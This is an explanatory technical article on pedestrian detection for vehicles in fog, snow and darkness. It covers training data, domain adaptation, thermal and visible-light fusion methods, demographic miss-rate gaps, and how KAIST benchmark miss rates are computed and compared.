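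The scores for people did not follow the overall pattern. After training on each condition, the network's score for people was lowest in fog, at 54%, and highest in snow, at 78%. Sakaridis and colleagues think that fog most affects small, distant objects, which already cover few pixels. The scores for road and pavement were lower in snow than in any other condition. They attribute this to road and pavement looking alike under snow.

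Adding bad-weather images to the training set does not necessarily hurt performance in good weather. Another network, HRNet, scored 80.4% on Cityscapes when trained on Cityscapes alone and 81.2% when trained on both Cityscapes and ACDC.

The same pattern appears with event cameras, even though developers expected them to cope well with the dark. These cameras record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of full frames. In *eTraM* (2024), a study of traffic monitoring, models trained only on daytime recordings did worse at night, while models trained on day and night recordings did about equally well in both.

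### Turning clear images into bad weather

Labelled images of people in fog or darkness are expensive to collect, so researchers also make them by altering clear images. To add fog, a program estimates the distance to each pixel and applies the fog formula given earlier. The people stay in the same place, so the boxes already drawn around them remain valid. In one study that Taylor and colleagues review, training on such images raised average precision for cars in real fog from 30.5% to 35.3%, but the test set had only 33 images.

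Synthetic fog of this kind is uniform and set in daylight, while real fog drifts in patches, glows in headlights and leaves water on the windscreen. The synthetic images also have too little noise. In the earlier example, fog reduces the dark jacket's contrast with the road from 20 brightness levels to just over 3. If the clear image has noise of 2 levels, the program reduces that too, to about 0.3, and the jacket still stands out by ten times the noise. A real camera adds its noise after the fog has reduced the contrast, so the jacket would stand out by less than twice the noise. A detector that does well on the synthetic image may therefore fail on the real one.

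Snow is harder to imitate. A program can add flakes to a picture, but real snow also buries kerbs and changes where people walk and what they wear. Artificial corruptions are still useful for finding fragile detectors, because they change the image and leave the scene alone. Michaelis and colleagues built a benchmark of artificially corrupted images in 2019, and Mahin and colleagues note that detectors lost a great deal of accuracy on it. Good results on such a test would not show that a detector is ready for winter, because the test leaves out snow's effects on streets and people.

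For night scenes, the usual approach is to have an image generator redraw daytime pictures as if they were taken after dark. But the generator can also erase or move people while their bounding boxes stay in place, so the detector learns to find pedestrians where there are none. George and colleagues tested three generators on the same 4,266 daytime images, starting from the day-trained Pedestron detector, which had a log-average miss rate of 20% at night.

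| Generator | Synthetic images only | With about 850 real night images added |
|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix | 37% | 19% |
| CycleGAN-Turbo | 21% | 16% |
| Contrastive-SDXL | 16% | 14% |

The team's own method, Contrastive-SDXL, used a fixed detector to check each redrawn image during training and penalised the generator whenever a pedestrian became hard to detect in the original box. With the 850 real images added, the result matched training on all 4,000 real night images. The team did not report a detector trained on those 850 images alone, so it is unclear how much the synthetic images contributed to this result. YOLO26 gained less from the synthetic images, improving from 19% to 18%.

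Scores for pedestrians also fell in one set of results from *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025). After training on generated weather images, they dropped from 0.28 to 0.24 in fog and from 0.22 to 0.17 at night, while the score for vehicles in fog rose from 0.52 to 0.56. The drop for pedestrians in fog is within the margin of error, but it gives no sign of a benefit. Image generators probably distort small figures before anything else.

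Another option is to add computer-generated people to the training images. In *Artificial Dummies for Urban Dataset Augmentation* (2020), a detector trained on daytime street images had a log-average miss rate of 41.9% on NightOwls, a dataset recorded at night and at dawn. One method of adding artificial people lowered that to 32.9%. NightOwls has also made labelled night images less scarce. Its training set alone contains 128,000 images, according to *Pedestrian Detection by Exemplar-Guided Contrastive Learning* (2021), although many are successive frames of the same drive.

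### Adapting without new labels

Domain adaptation adjusts a detector to new conditions using unlabelled images from them. In a common version, a second network is trained to predict from the detector's internal features whether an image shows clear or foggy weather. The detector is trained both to find objects and to produce features that prevent this prediction. Its features should then be the same in both kinds of weather.

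This works well on synthetic fog. Taylor and colleagues list one method that raised mean average precision from 18.8% to 27.6%, and a later one that raised it from 23.4% to 42.3%, close to the 45.6% possible with labelled foggy images. It works less well in real weather. Sakaridis and colleagues tried eight methods on ACDC, and six of them made the network worse. The best improved the score from 38.0% to 45.7%, while training on 100 labelled bad-weather images reached 47.1%, and training on all 1,600 reached 55.3%. One likely reason is that the two sets of images differ in content as well as in weather. If the night images contain fewer people, forcing the features to match overall may match people with something else.

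Test-time adaptation keeps adjusting the network while it is in use. The simplest form replaces the stored mean and standard deviation in the normalisation layers with values from recent frames, which would restore the lost edge in the example above. However, statistics from a few frames are unreliable, and a car entering a tunnel needs new ones immediately. Another approach adjusts each image before detection. Taylor and colleagues cite a method that predicts suitable defogging, colour and sharpening filters for each image. It raised mean average precision on a set of hazy photographs from 28.8% to 37.1%. Without the filters, the same detector reached 30.8% after training on the same data, so the filters added about six points.

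Large pretrained models may be less affected by domain shift because they were trained on a wide range of images. Zhang and colleagues describe detectors such as Grounding DINO and YOLO-World, which link images with text and can search for a type of road user from a written description. Broad training also seemed to help smaller models in *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested four general object detectors and four specialised pedestrian detectors, all with existing weights. The general detectors missed 5% to 13% of adults by day and 7% to 19% at night, while the specialised ones missed 27% to 35% by day and 50% to 73% at night. The test did not count false positives, so the general detectors may have missed fewer people simply because they reported more boxes.

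### Thermal detectors have the same problem

A thermal camera does not need light, but its images change with the temperature of the scene. On a cool evening, a face at 30 °C looks brighter than a road at 10 °C. On a summer afternoon, the asphalt may reach 45 °C, and the same face gives off about 18% less radiation than the road and looks darker. A detector trained only on winter images learns to associate people with brightness, which is wrong in these summer conditions. Images also vary between camera models, which differ in resolution, noise and the way they convert temperature into shades of grey.

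Most of the measurements here come from aerial work. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes large differences within and between sets of infrared drone footage, caused by sensors, weather and time of day. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), which is about detecting drones rather than filming from them, tested detectors on thermal datasets they had not trained on. For one dataset, the share of false detections rose from 3% to 76%. Both the camera and the scenery change in these comparisons, so they do not show how much is due to temperature or season. *Thermal-Det* (2026) found that two real thermal driving datasets differed from each other almost as much as computer-generated thermal images differed from real ones.

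Thermal training data are scarce, so developers often start with a detector pretrained on colour images and train it further on thermal ones. *WiSE-OD* (2025) reports that this improves results on similar thermal images but often makes the detector less robust to unfamiliar ones. The proposed remedy mixes the weights w of the network before and after the extra training:

w = (1 − α)·w_before + α·w_after

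With α between 0 and 1, the mixture keeps much of the accuracy gained from thermal images and some of the earlier robustness. It takes no extra computation to run, because the result is still a single network.

### Who gets missed more often?

An average miss rate can hide large differences between groups of people. Li and colleagues labelled people in four street datasets by apparent age and gender, and used existing skin-tone labels for one, BDD100K. They counted only people at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed. The table shows miss rates averaged over the eight detectors.

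| Group | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 19% | 38% |
| Children | 41% | 63% |
| Men | 17% | 33% |
| Women | 17% | 37% |
| Lighter skin | 27% | 47% |
| Darker skin | 27% | 44% |

The gap between children and adults is by far the largest, and all eight detectors showed it by day and at night. Size is a likely cause, because a child 1.1 m tall at 30 m appears as tall in the image as a 1.7 m adult at 46 m, and the people the detectors missed mostly had small bounding boxes. But Li and colleagues did not compare children with adults of the same height in pixels, so other causes, such as too few children in the training data, remain possible. The night figure for children is also uncertain, because the largest set of night images includes only 68 children.

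The detectors missed women and men equally often by day, but missed women slightly more often at night. The difference at night was statistically significant for six of the eight detectors, and the study does not establish its cause.

The evidence on skin tone is mixed. The first version of the study, in 2023, reported that detectors missed people with darker skin more often, and news outlets widely repeated the finding. The revised version of October 2024 found no significant difference on average, by day or at night. Three of the four general detectors missed people with lighter skin more often, by 2 to 4 percentage points with day and night combined.

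*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) suggests the opposite. It tested one detector, DETR, on artificially darkened photographs from FACET, a dataset labelled for perceived skin tone. With 1,000 images for each skin tone, the detector generally found people with lighter skin more often, but a second measure showed no significant difference. The two studies used different detectors, photographs and kinds of darkness, so neither refutes the other. At night, clothing and street lighting probably matter more than skin tone, because little of a distant pedestrian is exposed skin.

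## How does a detector combine visible and thermal images?

People can be hard to make out in a visible-light image when it is dark, or in a thermal image when they are in front of a sun-warmed wall. A detector that combines the two images well can find a person who is clear in only one of them. Most designs process each image in a separate branch of the network, merge the branches, and then output boxes and scores in a final stage.

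### One image pair, two branches

*Illumination-aware Faster R-CNN for Robust Multispectral Pedestrian Detection* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2018) presents a typical detector of this kind. The visible and thermal images enter separate branches, each a stack of layers that slide small filters over the image and record how strongly each patch matches each filter. Later layers respond to larger shapes, on an increasingly coarse grid. For an image of 640 by 512 pixels, each branch ends in a feature map of 80 by 64 cells. Each cell covers 8 by 8 pixels and holds several hundred numbers that represent what is there.

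Cell size affects how well the network detects distant people. The standard network used cells of 16 pixels, so a pedestrian 50 pixels tall was only about three cells tall. Halving the cell size lowered the miss rate by an average of 5.6 percentage points across six ways of combining the images.

To join the branches, the network stacks the two feature maps, so that each cell holds the numbers from both cameras. Another layer then reduces them to the original count by taking weighted sums:

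F = W·[F_V, F_T] + b

F_V and F_T are the visible and thermal features of one cell, and the network learns W and b in training. The detector uses the joined map F to propose regions that may contain a person. It then scores each region and adjusts the edges of its box.

### Where to join the branches

Designs differ most in the stage at which they combine the two images. Early fusion stacks the pixels, halfway fusion joins the feature maps computed from each image, and late fusion runs a complete detector on each image and merges the resulting bounding boxes.

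| Joining point | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Early (pixels) | Needs only one network, so it is the cheapest | Needs close alignment; noise from one image enters every later layer |
| Halfway (feature maps) | Each branch filters its own image first; tolerates small shifts | Runs two branches; needs paired images for training |
| Late (scores and boxes) | Each detector can train on images from one camera; one can work without the other | Cannot recover faint evidence that both detectors have already discarded |

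*Multispectral Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2016) found that joining the middle layers, called halfway fusion, worked best. Li and colleagues later compared six joining points on KAIST, a set of Korean street images from a visible and a thermal camera on a car roof. Halfway fusion missed 17.6% of people, compared with about 22.5% for the two earliest joining points. Li and colleagues suggest that the early layers carry too little meaning to combine usefully, while the last layers retain too little information about where things are. Merging scores gave similar results to halfway fusion, missing 17.4% or 18.4% depending on the version.

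Misalignment between the images harms early fusion most. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling*, trained detectors on FLIR's public street images, where the visible and thermal images are badly aligned. Early fusion did slightly worse overall than the thermal image alone, while halfway fusion did slightly better. Halfway fusion improved detection of bicycles the most, raising average precision from 63% to 70%. A bicycle is usually close to air temperature, so it stands out poorly in a thermal image.

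Careful alignment does not guarantee a gain from early fusion either. In *Aligned Radiometric RGB–Thermal Fusion for UAV Facade Anomaly Screening* (2026), Yang, Li and Liang aligned colour and thermal drone images of buildings to within about 3 pixels before stacking them. The thermal data helped to find loose cladding, but average accuracy over all classes was no better than with colour alone.

At night, all six of Li's designs missed more people than the thermal branch alone. On KAIST, Chen and colleagues' halfway detector beat both single-camera detectors overall, but it did worse than the visible detector by day and worse than the thermal detector at night. The weights W in the formula above are the same for every image, so the detector weights a dark visible image the same as a bright one.

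### Weighting the cameras by the light

Li and colleagues therefore added a small network that estimates whether the picture shows day or night. It shrinks the visible image to 56 by 56 pixels and passes it through two convolutional layers and two further layers. Its output q is the estimated probability of day. A gate then turns q into a weight w for the visible branch:

w = q / (1 + α·exp(−(q − 0.5)/β))

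The thermal branch gets 1 − w, and the final score s is

s = w·s_V + (1 − w)·s_T

The detector combines the corrections to the box edges in the same way. Training adjusts α and β from starting values of 0.1 and 1. With those starting values, the visible branch gets a weight of 0.09 in a likely night scene (q = 0.1) and 0.84 in a likely day scene (q = 0.9). If the visible branch scores a person in the dark at 0.2 and the thermal branch scores them at 0.9, the combined score with the night weights is 0.84. Equal weights would give 0.55.

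With this gate, the miss rate was only 0.7 points lower than with equal weights, but 5 points lower than with a hard switch that used the visible camera by day and the thermal camera at night. The thermal image evidently helps in daylight too. At night, the weighted detector still missed slightly more people than the thermal branch alone. It took 0.21 seconds to process each image on a desktop graphics card of the period, long enough for a car at 60 km/h to travel 3.5 m.

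Whether it is day or night is also only a rough guide to how much a camera can see. The small network learned only from day and night labels, so it may well give the visible branch a high weight in thick fog at noon. It also sets one weight for the whole image, even if one pavement is lit and the other is dark.

Guan, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Fusion of Multispectral Data Through Illumination-aware Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, used the same estimate differently. Their network has one final stage for day and another for night, each receiving features from both cameras, and uses the estimate to mix their outputs. It therefore learns how people look in each kind of light without having to favour one camera.

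Other designs set the weights locally. In *GFD-SSD* (2019), Zheng, Izzat and Ziaee placed gates between two fast detectors that let the network adjust the features separately at each position. Gating every feature map kept the number of candidate boxes at 8,732, whereas stacking the two detectors' maps doubled it to 17,464. The most accurate version gated alternate maps and ran twice as fast as fusion networks that first propose regions.

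Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Aligned Cross-Modal Learning for Multispectral Pedestrian Detection*, weighted each region by how firmly a branch judged it. If p is the branch's probability that the region contains a person, the weight is

|p − (1 − p)| = |2p − 1|

A branch with an uncertain output of p = 0.5 gets a weight of zero, but one that misclassifies a dark patch as empty road, with p = 0.1, still gets a weight of 0.8. Another weight reduces the visible features when they contradict the thermal ones. This protects the detector when the visible camera is blinded, but not when the thermal camera is.

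### Letting one image search the other

All of these methods combine a cell in one image with the cell at the same position in the other. Cross-attention lets a cell draw on any part of the other image. Bie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Pedestrian Detection with Uncertain Modality*, use it in both directions between each pair of cameras. When the thermal image searches the visible one, the network computes a query Q_i for each thermal position i, and a key K_j and a value V_j for each visible position j. The dot product of a query and a key measures how well the two positions match. The weights A_ij and the output F_i are

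A_ij = exp(Q_i·K_j/√c) / Σ_k exp(Q_i·K_k/√c)

F_i = Σ_j A_ij·V_j

where c is the length of each query. If one visible position has a match of 2 and two others have a match of 0, their weights are 79%, 11% and 11%. The thermal position then receives mostly the features of the best match, even if that match is several cells away.

The weights always add up to 1, so a thermal position receives visible features even when the visible image is black. Bie and colleagues add a router, a small network that outputs 1 for a camera if its image is available and 0 if not. A 0 switches off every exchange with that camera. Available images can still contain distractions, such as street lamps and reflections on the road, so another step uses CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned pictures, to suppress them. Their detector also accepts near-infrared images, which show clothing texture at night if a lamp lights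 the scene.

Cross-attention takes a lot of computation because it compares every position in one map with every position in the other. Two maps of 80 by 64 cells have 5,120 positions each, which makes 26 million comparisons in each direction. Many designs shrink the maps first. With 20 by 16 cells, the number falls to about 100,000, but each cell then covers 32 by 32 pixels, which makes it taller than a pedestrian 50 m away in the earlier camera example.

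State-space models avoid the comparisons. They read the map as a sequence of cells and carry a running summary h from one to the next:

h_k = A·h_(k−1) + B·x_k

y_k = C·h_k + D·x_k

Here x_k is the current cell and y_k is the output. A controls how much of the old summary remains, B controls how much of the new cell enters it, and C controls how the model turns the summary into output. D passes some of the current cell directly to the output. In the Mamba version, B and C depend on the input, so the model can learn to skip empty background. Computation grows in proportion to the number of cells rather than its square.

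*Multispectral State-Space Feature Fusion* (Shen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) combines the two images by swapping their C matrices, so that the network reads the visible summary with the thermal image's matrix and vice versa. A parallel path uses the same parameters for both images to bring out shapes that appear in both, which is meant to help with a person who is faint in each image but whose outline is consistent across them. The full detector needed 141 billion operations per image pair, compared with 422 billion when the team replaced the fusion module with an attention-based one.

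A detector that needs fewer operations can still be slower. *DRPFNet* (Wang and Li, 2026) lists 78 milliseconds per image pair for Fusion-Mamba, another state-space design, and 26 and 31 milliseconds for two attention-based ones. The paper's own network takes 30 milliseconds. It separates fine edges, which are clearest in visible images, from the coarse shapes that dominate thermal ones. A plain version that only stacks the feature maps takes 12 milliseconds. Rearranging how the fused features pass between scales accounted for about half of the total gain in average precision on M3FD, another set of paired images, and added no time. The edge and shape processing accounted for the other half and added 18 milliseconds. At 60 km/h, a vehicle travels 30 cm in that time, far less than it travels during a half-second delay before braking.

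### When the same person appears in two places

Two cameras cannot occupy the same spot, so they see a person from slightly different angles. If they are a distance b apart, the shift between their images is

shift = f·b/d

where d is the distance to the person and f is the focal length in pixels. For an image 640 pixels wide that spans 50 degrees, f is about 690. Suppose the visible camera sits behind the windscreen and the thermal camera on the bumper, 1 m lower. A person then shifts by 69 pixels at 10 m but by only 14 at 50 m, so no single correction aligns the whole scene. Timing adds to the error. If one camera fires 20 milliseconds late, a cyclist crossing 20 m ahead at 5 m/s appears about 3 pixels further along.

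KAIST largely avoids the difference in angle with a beam splitter, a half-transparent mirror that gives both cameras the same view. Even so, Zhang and colleagues found that more than half of the people appeared in different positions in the two images, mostly less than 10 pixels apart. When they shifted the visible image 6 pixels horizontally and 6 vertically, the miss rate of an ordinary halfway detector rose from 15% to as much as 25%, depending on the direction of the shift.

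Their solution moves the region of interest, the part of the feature map that the detector examines for one candidate person. The network takes a slightly enlarged region from both maps, joins the two, and predicts how far the person in the visible image is from the person in the thermal image:

t_x = (x_V − x_T)/w_T

t_y = (y_V − y_T)/h_T

Here x and y are the coordinates of the centres of the person's boxes in the two images, and w_T and h_T are the width and height of the thermal box. If the thermal box is 20 pixels wide and the person appears 6 pixels further right in the visible image, t_x is 0.3. The network then extracts the visible features again at the corrected position. Random shifts of the visible region during training prepare the network for cameras mounted differently.

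In a test with sideways shifts of up to 10 pixels, these changes and the confidence weights described above reduced the average miss rate from 21% to 9%. But training needs a separate box for each person in each image, so the team relabeled nearly 60,000 pedestrians. Realignment also cannot help when a person is outside one camera's view, as with 12.5% of the boxes in CVC-14, another driving dataset. *Weakly Aligned Feature Fusion for Multi-modal Object Detection* (2022) extended the method to depth images and to detection in three dimensions.

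Deformable sampling corrects position at a finer scale. An ordinary filter of 3 by 3 cells reads nine fixed neighbours. A deformable one adds a learned offset Δp_k to each:

y(p) = Σ_k w_k·x(p + p_k + Δp_k)

Here p is the centre of the filter, p_k the usual step to a neighbour and w_k the filter's weight for it. The network computes the offsets from the image, so they can differ between a near pedestrian and a distant one. The detector MBNet used such filters in 2020 to align its candidate regions. Later designs, such as DAMSDet, use deformable cross-attention, in which each position samples a few learned points in the other image instead of being compared with every point. This tolerates shifts with much less computation than full attention.

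The network learns the offsets from its detection errors, so nobody has to label them. However, nothing checks whether an offset leads to the same person in the other image, and a bumper knocked out of position could produce shifts that were absent from the training data.

### Using several frames

A pedestrian hidden behind a parked car may have been in plain view a moment earlier. *Strip-Fusion* (Kanu-Asiegbu, Jotwani and Du, 2026) uses short sequences of visible and thermal image pairs to detect people in the last frame. Two branches process each frame with filters that adapt to the sequence. A fusion module interleaves the rows of the visible and thermal feature maps and mixes them along rows and columns. It then divides the maps into patches, mixes the patches from all frames, and returns the result to both branches. Each branch outputs its own bounding boxes.

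The training also includes a loss, or penalty, to keep one camera from dominating. For each training example, the program checks which branch's 300 best boxes overlap the hand-drawn ones more closely on average, and treats that branch as the more reliable. It then measures how similar the features inside each pair of boxes are. With c_ij for the similarity of boxes i and j, a branch's pattern of similarities is

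m_ij = exp(c_ij) / Σ_k exp(c_ik)

and the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

L = Σ_i Σ_j m_ij(strong)·log[m_ij(strong)/m_ij(weak)]

If a row for two boxes is 0.7 and 0.3 in the stronger branch but 0.5 and 0.5 in the weaker one, that row adds 0.08 to the penalty, while matching rows add nothing. The weaker branch learns to group the boxes as the stronger one does, for example by giving two pedestrians similar features and a lamp post different ones. The penalty needs hand-drawn boxes, so it applies only in training, and the detector can't use it on the road to judge which camera is working better.

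The penalty lowered the miss rate from 9.8% to 8.0% with three frames on KAIST, but raised it from 17% to 19% with seven frames on CVC-14. One likely reason is that the program takes features from the same box position in every frame. Three frames at KAIST's spacing span 0.3 seconds, in which a person walking at 1.5 m/s moves 45 cm. Seven frames at that spacing span 0.9 seconds, in which the person moves 1.35 m and may leave the box.

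Adding earlier frames has mixed value. On KAIST, the single-frame version had a lower overall miss rate than the three-frame version. For heavily hidden people, whom earlier frames should help most to detect, using three frames reduced misses from 47% to 41%. Speed is a more serious obstacle. The network processed 2.7 frames per second with three-frame sequences and 1.6 with seven. At those rates, a car at 60 km/h travels 6 m and 10 m between results, so this version of the network is too slow for emergency braking.

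### Merging two scores by Bayes' rule

Late fusion leaves both detectors unchanged and combines what they report. Chen and colleagues derive the combined score from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause from the evidence for it. They assume that the sensors are independent given the class: once it is known that a person is there, the visible image says nothing more about how the thermal image will look. Then

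p(y | x₁, x₂) ∝ p(y | x₁)·p(y | x₂) / p(y)

where y is the class, x₁ and x₂ are the two images, and p(y) is the prior, the probability of the class before anyone looks. If "person" and "no person" are equally likely beforehand, scores a and b combine to

p = a·b / [a·b + (1 − a)·(1 − b)]

Scores of 0.6 and 0.8 give 0.48/(0.48 + 0.08), or about 0.86. The result is higher than either score because two independent signs of a person are stronger evidence than one. The table keeps the thermal score at 0.8 and compares this rule with two simpler ones.

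| Visible score | Bayes' rule | Average | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

If an oncoming headlight blinds the visible camera, a score of 0.5 from that camera would leave the thermal result at 0.80, because 0.5 favours neither answer. A score of 0.1 would count as strong evidence that nobody is there and pull the combined result down to 0.31, below a threshold of 0.5. The output for a blinded camera must therefore mean "unknown" rather than "nobody is there", but ordinary detectors have no output for "unknown". They are trained to give low scores to everything without a labelled person, and a patch of glare can look like any other background.

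The rule treats a missing box differently from a low score. If the visible detector outputs no box, Chen and colleagues keep the thermal score of 0.8. The harm from a blinded camera can therefore depend on the score below which the visible detector discards boxes before fusion. If it discards boxes below 0.2, the person keeps a score of 0.8, but if it passes on a box with a score of 0.1, the person's score drops to 0.31. Ignoring missing boxes also has a drawback, because a clear view of an empty pavement does not correct a false thermal detection.

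Averaging the two detectors' scores works badly when one detector misses a person. In an example from Chen and colleagues, one person gets 0.80 and 0.70 from the two detectors, and another gets 0.85 from the visible detector alone. Averaging ranks the first person lower, at 0.75, even though both detectors found them. Bayes' rule gives that person 0.90. On KAIST, averaging missed more people than either camera alone, while keeping the higher score beat both early and halfway fusion. Strip-Fusion averages its scores, but first discards every box that has no match in the other branch, which removes false positives but also any person whom only one branch finds.

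Both assumptions behind the 0.86 are simplifications. When the priors are unequal, a score equal to the prior adds no information. If only one candidate box in ten contained a person, combining a score of 0.1 with the thermal score would leave the result at 0.80. Chen and colleagues found that equal priors worked at least as well as priors counted from the data, perhaps because detector scores are not true probabilities. Neural networks are often overconfident, and when the team added a detector from another group, they had to rescale and shift its scores first.

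The independence assumption fails when the same cause affects both cameras. A distant, half-hidden person is hard to find in either image, and dense fog weakens both. Two scores of 0.8 combine to 0.94, but if the second detector only repeats the first one's evidence, the combined score should stay at 0.8. The rule still improved detection when Chen and colleagues applied it to detectors that shared the same images. This result shows that the rule can rank boxes well, but it doesn't show that 94% of boxes with a score of 0.94 contain a person.

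The rule itself could also weight the scores by visibility. With equal priors, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), of the two scores. Raising the visible odds to a power between 0 and 1 reduces their influence, and a power of 0 removes it. With a power of 0.1, the visible score of 0.1 lowers the thermal score of 0.8 only to 0.76. Choosing the power for each scene is difficult because it requires a separate, trustworthy estimate of how well the camera can see.

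## What do the visible–thermal benchmarks measure, and how well do detectors score?

Most of the miss rates in the previous section come from KAIST, a set of street images named after the Korean institute that published it in 2015. A detector's score on KAIST depends heavily on which labels the researchers used and which people they counted, so two papers can report very different scores for the same detector.

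### Seventy-nine minutes of traffic

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2015), in *Multispectral Pedestrian Detection*, drove through ordinary traffic by day and at night with a visible-light camera and a thermal camera, each taking 20 images a second. The dataset contains 95,328 image pairs, or about 79 minutes of video, with 103,128 hand-drawn boxes marking 1,182 different people. Each image measures 640 by 512 pixels, but the thermal camera recorded at 320 by 256, so the team enlarged the thermal images to match. A person 55 pixels tall in the dataset was only about 27 pixels tall on the thermal sensor.

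KAIST's annotators saw the colour and thermal images side by side, because distant people at night hardly show up in colour. A person who appeared in neither image probably has no bounding box, so detectors aren't penalised for missing them. KAIST therefore measures how well detectors find people who are visible in at least one image, but not how often both cameras fail to capture someone.

The test set has 1,455 daytime and 797 night-time image pairs, taken at one pair per second from recordings that the training set does not use. Cao, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Box-level Segmentation Supervised Deep Neural Networks*, count 1,356 pedestrian labels in it. The average person stays in view for 3.7 seconds and so appears in about four test images, which suggests that the test set includes only about 360 different people.

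### Faulty labels

Many of the original boxes were wrong. Li, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Multispectral Pedestrian Detection via Simultaneous Detection and Segmentation*, found boxes much larger than the small figures inside them, people with the wrong label or none, and people who appeared in different places in the two images, especially when the car was turning. Another group had already corrected the test labels, and according to Li and colleagues, using the corrected labels changes miss rates by more than 15 percentage points.

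Li and colleagues then relabelled 7,601 training images, and their detector's miss rate fell from 11.6% to about 7.5%. Errors fell 24% in daytime images and 56% in night images, where loosely drawn boxes had hurt accuracy most. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues added a third set of labels, with separate boxes for each camera.

Published miss rates for the 2015 baseline detector vary widely. Hwang and colleagues first reported 64.8%. The project page by Hwang, Park and colleagues, *KAIST Multispectral Pedestrian Detection Benchmark*, later listed 54.4%, and Zheng and colleagues quoted 50.5%. Yang, Xu and Wang (2023) give 41.7% in *Cascaded information enhancement and cross-modal attention feature fusion for multispectral pedestrian detection*, probably because they used the corrected test labels. The project page acknowledges that people have reported results under different settings and directs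 them to a common leaderboard.

### The "reasonable" setting

Most papers report results for KAIST's "reasonable" setting, which excludes people who are less than 55 pixels tall or more than about half hidden. Caltech, an older benchmark for visible cameras, has a similar rule. It includes only people who are over 50 pixels tall and less than 35% hidden, according to the survey by Cao and colleagues.

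The camera's geometry shows how far away a person 55 pixels tall is. The image spans 39 degrees from top to bottom over 512 pixels, so the focal length in pixels is

f = 256 / tan(19.5°) ≈ 723

A person 1.7 m tall then covers 55 pixels at a distance of

d = 1.7 × 723 / 55 ≈ 22 m

The standard score therefore leaves out most adults beyond about 22 m and a child 1.1 m tall beyond about 14 m. With the half-second delay used earlier, a car can stop within 22 m from about 52 km/h on a dry road and from about 37 km/h on a slippery one. To stop within 14 m on a dry road, it can be travelling at no more than about 40 km/h.

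Hwang and colleagues also considered stopping distance when they grouped people by size. They assumed town speeds of 30 to 55 km/h and took braking distances of 11 to 28 m from the British Highway Code. The 55-pixel limit excludes people at the far end of that range. Kanu-Asiegbu and colleagues give results for each size group, counting only people in plain view. The table shows log-average miss rates for their detector, Strip-Fusion, and for MS-DETR, a detector from 2024.

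| Height in the image | Distance of a 1.7 m adult | MS-DETR | Strip-Fusion, single frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 115 pixels | Under 11 m | 0% | 0% |
| 45 to 115 pixels | 11 to 27 m | 10% | 13% |
| Under 45 pixels | Over 27 m | 32% | 34% |

On a dry road, a car travelling faster than about 59 km/h needs more than 27 m to stop, so it depends on detecting the most distant group, shown in the bottom row. Results for the nearest group hardly separate good detectors from weak ones, since an ordinary detector using only the colour image also had a miss rate of 0%. For heavily hidden people, the two detectors in the table had miss rates of 49% and 47%. MS-DETR's miss rate rises from 6.1% to 20.6% when everyone is included.

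The results in the bottom row look much worse than those from Jobert and colleagues' field trials, in which average confidence stayed high out to at least 90 m, but the tests differ. The field trials reported confidence scores for a few people in plain view. KAIST has busy streets and limits the number of false positives, and its wide view puts fewer pixels on each distant person.

It is harder to tell how well detectors find cyclists, because none of the three papers described below gives a separate miss rate for them. KAIST has a cyclist label, alongside "person", "people" for groups that annotators could not separate, and "person?" for doubtful cases. Of the 103,128 boxes, 86,152 are labelled "person", so at most about 17,000 can be cyclists. Yang and colleagues counted all four labels as pedestrians, as did Zheng and colleagues. Li and colleagues treated cyclists as background in the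 part of their training that marks out people's shapes.

### How many false alarms the score allows

The nine false-positive levels behind the log-average miss rate run from 0.01 to 1 false positives per image (FPPI), evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. With m₁ to m₉ for the miss rates at those levels, their geometric mean is

MR = exp[(1/9)·Σ ln(m_i)]

If a detector never lands exactly on one of the nine values, the usual rule takes the nearest point below it, as TU Delft describes for EuroCity Persons. An invented detector might have these results:

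| False positives per image | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0.010 | 40% |
| 0.018 | 30% |
| 0.032 | 24% |
| 0.056 | 18% |
| 0.10 | 14% |
| 0.18 | 10% |
| 0.32 | 8% |
| 0.56 | 6% |
| 1.0 | 4% |

The geometric mean is 13.4%, compared with an ordinary average of 17.1%. A geometric mean responds to relative changes, so finding two more people in every hundred improves the score more where the miss rate is already low. At the bottom of the table, this would lower the miss rate from 4% to 2% and the score to 12.4%. At the top, it would lower the miss rate from 40% to 38% and the score only to 13.3%. Yet the top is closer to what emergency braking requires, because it has the fewest false alarms.

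Even the top row of the table allows far too many false positives. At 20 images a second, one per hundred images means one every five seconds, or 720 an hour. At the rate in the bottom row, the detector produces 20 every second. A tracker would remove many of these, but without a tracker, a detector would need a rate 720 times lower than the benchmark's strictest to produce only one false positive an hour.

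KAIST's test set is too small to measure such a rate. With 797 night images, an FPPI of 0.01 is about eight false positives, so a few reflections or warm lamp posts can noticeably shift the low-FPPI end of a detector's night-time curve.

### Scores since 2015

The table below gives log-average miss rates in the "reasonable" setting. The first three rows come from Yang and colleagues. The others come from Kanu-Asiegbu and colleagues, except the WCCNet figures, which come from *WCCNet* (Wang, Chai and colleagues, 2023).

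| Detector | Year | All | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with hand-designed features | 2015 | 41.7% | 39.2% | 48.3% |
| Halfway fusion, original version | 2016 | 25.8% | 24.9% | 26.6% |
| Illumination-aware Faster R-CNN | 2018 | 15.7% | 14.6% | 18.3% |
| AR-CNN (Zhang and colleagues) | 2019 | 9.3% | 9.9% | 8.4% |
| MLPD | 2021 | 7.6% | 8.0% | 7.0% |
| WCCNet | 2023 | 7.4% | 8.6% | 4.7% |
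| MS-DETR | 2024 | 6.1% | 7.8% | 3.2% |
| Strip-Fusion, single frame | 2026 | 7.4% | 9.1% | 4.3% |

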